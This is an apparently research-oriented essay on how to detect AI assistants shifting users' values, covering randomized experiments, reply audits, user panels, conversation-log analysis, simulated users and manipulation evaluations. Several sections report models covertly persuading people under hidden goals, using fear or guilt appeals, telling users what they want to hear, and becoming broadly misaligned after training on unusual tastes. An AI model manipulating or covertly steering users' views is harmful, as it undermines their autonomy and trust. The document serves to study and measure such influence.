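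The researchers could describe the study as a test of a new assistant for everyday tasks, which is true but incomplete. Rahman and colleagues similarly told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI. The surveys should include questions on sport, travel and other topics so that the policy questions don't stand out. At the end, participants would say what they thought the study was about.

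Researchers can also measure participants' wish to please them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017) by hinting at the answers they wanted. In the furniture study, the researchers could tell a few hundred extra participants that they expect the assistant's users to favour shorter prison sentences, and tell others the opposite. If these blunt hints barely affected the answers, a vague suspicion about the study's purpose should matter even less.

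### Dropout

Some people will stop using the assistant, and dropout can create a false effect if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose an extra 2% of the leaning group leaves because they dislike the furniture, and their policy scores are 1 SD below the group's average. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average among those who remain rises by 0.02 SD, more than half of the effect the study is designed to detect.

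Velez and colleagues checked whether response rates or the kinds of people who responded differed between groups, and found no sign of either. The furniture study should do the same, and should pay people to answer the surveys even if they have stopped using the assistant. Since the researchers will know everyone's original opinions, they can also give more weight to respondents who resemble those who dropped out.

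### Consent and debriefing

The consent form should tell participants roughly what they are agreeing to without revealing the assistant's leaning, because revealing it would spoil the experiment. The form could say that the assistant may favour certain suggestions, that some people will have a conversation meant to persuade them, and that the study will ask about a wide range of opinions. It should also say that researchers will read some conversations, because people tell assistants private things. Participants would have to agree in advance to receive surveys from other senders, or the final poll would use their answers without permission.

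The design should also limit possible harm. No furniture company should pay for the recommendations, and the assistant should drop its leaning if a participant is in distress. In the positive control, the assistant should argue for longer prison sentences with half the participants and shorter ones with the other half, so that it doesn't push the whole group in one political direction. The researchers should not run that part just before an election.

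After the last survey, the researchers should tell all participants which version they had, what it favoured and why they weren't told earlier. Rahman and colleagues told their participants the real purpose at the end of the session and let them withdraw their data. In this experiment, participants would wait up to four months to be told, which is a drawback of measuring lasting effects. The researchers should report how many people in each group withdrew their data, since unequal withdrawals could bias the results in the same way as dropout.

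Telling people about an influence may not undo it, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with their opinionated writing assistant. Participants in the positive control should therefore also receive the best arguments for the other side. The researchers can't counter an effect of pale wood on politics in the same way, because they won't know whether it exists until they analyse the results.

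## Watching for value drift among users of deployed assistants

Most users of AI assistants have whichever model the company has released and will never take part in an experiment like that one, which assigns tastes in furniture at random. Researchers can still look for value drift among them by testing the assistant's replies, surveying users repeatedly, analysing their conversations or using another model to simulate them.

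### Auditing the replies

An audit tests the assistant without involving its users. The auditor writes a set of requests, such as one for a table that suits a small living room, sends each one many times and counts what the assistant recommends. If pale wood makes up a far larger share of the recommended tables than of the tables in shops, the assistant favors pale wood.

Models have leanings of this kind even where no answer is better than another. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 features of short answers, including length, alphabetical order and vowel sounds, and found that models had strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them. When a model both listed the options and ranked them, the two steps interacted in unexpected ways. An auditor who supplies five tables to rank may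 therefore get a different result from one who lets the assistant list its own.

An audit's results also depend on which options it compares. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. An audit using lamps that differ only in brand would therefore exaggerate the leaning that most shoppers encounter. A leaning towards pale wood might be more persistent, since neither pale nor dark wood is better.

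*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tested brand preferences in 102 models that were available in early October 2026. Its questions were short and gave no personal context, and it cautions that such questions can fail to predict how models behave in realistic use. An assistant that remembers details of a user's flat may recommend different tables to that user than to a stranger. Auditors can partly allow for this by varying what they say about themselves. For example, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes asking models for the best album ever made, sometimes adding that the user loves music, or is a man or a woman.

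An auditor could ask the same models about taste and politics to see whether their leanings on the two are linked. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives some reason to expect a link. Researchers gave models extra training on left-wing or right-wing economic views, and the models' answers about everyday tastes then leaned slightly the same way. On the study's scale, left-wing training shifted answers about food and drink by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for questions meant as a neutral check. Because answers to the neutral questions also shifted, some of the effect may come from the scoring.

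A correlation across models would also be less certain than it looked, because many of the 102 models come from the same few companies and resemble each other. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could catch it by sending the same requests over time and checking whether the replies become more political. That works for an assistant that slips political arguments into its replies. But if a taste for pale wood changed the woman's politics, the replies would discuss tables and never mention politics. An audit could find that the assistant favors pale wood, but it couldn't show that she had adopted the taste, let alone that her politics had changed as a result.

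### Surveying users as models change

In a panel study, researchers ask the same consenting users about their tastes and political views every month or so. Answers often change for reasons other than the assistant, so a panel alone can't show what caused a change. In the eight-week experiment, participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before any covert persuasion began. If the persuasion had started on the first day and there had been no control group, researchers might have attributed the increase to it.

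Companies sometimes release a new model to some users before others, which can provide a comparison group. Suppose a new model that favours pale wood reaches half of a panel in March and the rest in June. The researchers compare how much each half's support for shorter prison sentences changed between February and May, a method called difference-in-differences:

| | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
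| Updated in March | 3.10 | 3.18 | +0.08 |
| Not yet updated | 3.02 | 3.07 | +0.05 |

$$\text{estimated effect} = 0.08 - 0.05 = 0.03 \text{ points}$$

The method compares changes in opinion, so the two halves can start with different opinions. But it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received the update, which is called the parallel trends assumption. If the company updates paying subscribers first, and subscribers were already becoming more lenient for other reasons, the calculation will wrongly attribute that change to the new model. Researchers should check whether the two halves' answers moved together in earlier months, though this can't guarantee that they would have kept doing so.

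The comparison also requires that people who haven't received the update be unaffected by it. They might be affected if they live with someone who has received it, or if they read about the new model and change how they use the old one. Dropout can bias the comparison too, especially in an unpaid panel. Even though participants in the eight-week experiment were paid, only 74% to 84% of them answered the weekly question about basic income.

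When an update reaches users in several waves, comparisons between groups can also mislead if its effect grows with time. Suppose the new model shifts opinion by 0.02 points in every month of use, and one group gets it in January and another in April. During April, both groups shift by 0.02 points, so using the January group as the comparison would make the update appear to have no effect. Researchers should compare newly updated users only with people who haven't yet received the update, which becomes impossible once everyone has it.

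The best solution is for the company to randomise the order of updates, which would turn the release into an experiment. Even then, a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. It may favour pale wood, flatter people less and answer questions about prisons differently. A reliable difference between the groups would therefore show that the update had changed users' views, but not that a change in their taste in furniture was responsible. It would also take thousands of people to detect an effect as small as the one the furniture experiment was designed to find.

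### Reading conversation logs

A company can also look for changes in what its users write. The largest published analysis in this area, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for conversations that might disempower people, defined as leaving them with false beliefs or value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or leading them to act against their values.

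To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models do most of the reading. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

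The category closest to value drift covers people who let the assistant make their moral judgements, for example by repeatedly asking whether they or their partner is in the wrong. Sharma and colleagues found no case where this had demonstrably distorted a user's values. But they could recognise such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people whose values have gradually changed may not regret the change. They did find users who regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and some of them said "it wasn't me".

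This method would probably miss the woman. The rating guide treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless, so her questions about lamps and lentils would score "none". The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen her change over time.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In over 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months, which a release alone wouldn't explain. People discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single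 cause.

A change in who uses an assistant can look like value drift. Suppose 35% of an assistant's older users and 60% of its younger ones favour shorter prison sentences. If the share of younger users grows from 20% to 44%, overall support in the logs rises from 40% to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind. Following the same people removes this problem, but it requires the company to link each person's conversations over many months, which is much more intrusive and should require consent.

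Even then, the subjects people raise may change. Somebody who starts a job in a prison will write about prisons differently, whatever the assistant has recommended. Most people also seldom mention politics to an assistant, and some of what they write may be text it drafted for them earlier. Logs are therefore better for finding conversations that deserve a closer look than for measuring political opinions. User ratings are no substitute, because people gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe than to others.

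### Simulating the users

Researchers can study simulated users cheaply and without seeking consent. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) assembled 2,400 histories of a user talking with an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. People wrote 40% of the histories, and a language model generated the rest. Each history follows the user's beliefs about health, politics, personal values or products. Some of these beliefs change because of new evidence, while others come under pressure without new evidence.

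*BeliefShift* had seven models, all from around 2024, read finished conversations and estimate what the user believed. The user's beliefs were already in the script, so nothing a model wrote could alter them. The paper therefore doesn't measure whether an assistant changes anyone's opinions, even though its subtitle mentions "opinion drift". Each history also records beliefs in only one of the four areas, so even a scripted change in product preferences couldn't spread to politics.

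One of its scores is meant to show whether a model holds steady when there is no new evidence:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\hat{\Delta}\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\hat{\Delta}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here Δ is the change in the user's scripted beliefs during a session, Δ̂ is the change in the model's estimate, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the user's beliefs stay the same, Δ is zero and the model gets a perfect 1, however much its estimate has moved. If the beliefs change, a model that follows the change exactly scores close to 0. The formula therefore doesn't measure resistance to drift, and the reported differences between models on this score mean little.

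A more direct approach is to have a model play the user and report its opinions before and after a conversation. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such reports match real people's. They asked 391 British adults for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, personality and other details.

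Real people often kept their original opinion but changed it by a lot when they did, whereas the models shifted more often and by less. This is a serious flaw in a test for value drift, because researchers would be looking for many small shifts. Descriptions of the person's background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions, which failed altogether without the real starting opinions.

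Averages were more accurate, but not accurate enough to reliably detect an effect as small as the political one in the furniture experiment. On a five-point scale, the models' average final opinions differed from the real averages by 0.01 to 0.12 points. The effect in the furniture experiment was 0.036 SD, which would be about 0.04 points if opinions had an SD of 1.2.

Better simulators are possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulated users on how closely their beliefs moved like a person's during a conversation. Ordinary prompted models scored 64, a human reference scored 80, and a simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability scored 81. But any spillover in such a simulator would depend on how its designers had connected the beliefs, and researchers are trying to find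 out whether a taste in tables is connected to a view of prisons.

Models can also connect tastes and morals in ways that people may not. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. None of these answers was plainly harmful, but the model then gave "misaligned" answers, such as harmful advice, to 15.9% of a standard set of unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect, and the results were similar with a second model.

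The models followed the sequence in the woman's story, from a trivial taste to a change in moral outlook. Woodruff suggests that models associate unpopular tastes with a misaligned character, so training on the tastes brings out the rest of the character. A person who comes to like an ugly building has no obvious reason to become crueller, and experiments on people have found that changes in liking seldom spread far. A model playing a user with a new taste in furniture might still change the user's politics to match, because it has learned which opinions tend to go with which tastes. The effect might be weaker in these simulated users, because researchers usually just instruct a model to play a user, whereas Woodruff retrained the models.

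The effect is also inconsistent across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied a better-known version, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave more generally. Only 2 of 12 open-source models showed this effect consistently, and it appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the main task.

Woodruff's result suggests that a company could unintentionally change a deployed assistant's moral advice by retraining it to favour an unusual style. If that advice then shifted users' views, researchers running a panel study could mistake the shift for spillover from taste.

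### What manipulation tests measure

AI companies have begun testing whether their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro is one of the largest, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the model tried to change people's minds about a public policy, how to divide an investment between two funds, or which of two invented food supplements to choose. A control group instead read cards arguing for one side.

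Participants rated their opinion of the assigned topic before and after. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The evaluation also asked what they thought of the model and how much they trusted AI in general. But its reported results include no moral or political views beyond the assigned topic, so it can't detect spillover.

Adding such a measure would be easy. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the policy experiments one of three policies, so they could also ask about the other two and calculate a transfer ratio, as Coppock and Green did with newspaper opinion pieces. Asking people in the supplement experiments about public policy would come closer to testing whether a trivial influence spreads. But the model was least persuasive about supplements, so there might be little change to spread.

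Counting suspicious phrases in a model's replies wouldn't show how much users' views had changed. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers told the model to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but neither was reliably more effective. The tactics were more common in conversations with simulated participants than with real people, so a test using only simulated users would have overstated how often the model used them with real people.

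Other tests do not measure human attitudes. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) scores how models behave in 13,590 scenarios involving several AI agents, including sales and bargaining. Such tests can identify a model that will manipulate, but an assistant could change people's tastes without manipulating anyone.

### Deciding whether drift is objectionable

Suppose a panel study showed that an assistant had made its users more supportive of shorter prison sentences. The users might have learned something true about prisons, or the assistant might have misled them. Researchers can't tell which happened from the size and direction of the change, and people who already favour shorter sentences will tend to welcome it.

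*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an assistant's influence against deliberative polling, a process that people with different politics might accept as fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Pollsters record the participants' opinions before and after. If conversations with an assistant move opinions in the same directions, Hewitt and colleagues count that as initial evidence that the assistant's influence is benign.

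They tested this with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned three-quarters of participants to discuss a set of proposals with a model, and the rest to chat with one about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after the political conversations as they had in the polls. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

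The travel conversations showed no such pattern. This is one of the few times researchers have measured political views after a trivial conversation with an assistant. But as with the chats about cats and dogs, the conversations weren't meant to change anyone's tastes, and the comparison would miss a political shift unrelated to the direction of the polls.

The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the political conversations with a model, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, though the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, whereas people in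 a deliberative poll meet others who disagree with them.

A deliberative poll is an imperfect standard because experts have to choose what participants read, and the results go out of date. An assistant might also justifiably move opinion the other way, for instance by supplying an important fact that the poll's participants never heard. Half of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is hardly neutral on that subject.

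The standard is especially unsuited to spillover because it compares only people's final opinions. If a liking for pale wood made users favour shorter prison sentences, and a deliberative poll had moved people the same way, the assistant would do well by this standard even though its users hadn't considered any arguments about prisons.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can have different causes. Deliberation is attractive because people change their minds for reasons they can examine. If pale wood reminded the woman of Norway, and she then read about Norwegian prisons, she might end up with good reasons for her new view. If she just felt more lenient and never wondered why, she would have no good reasons for her view, even if it happened to be right.
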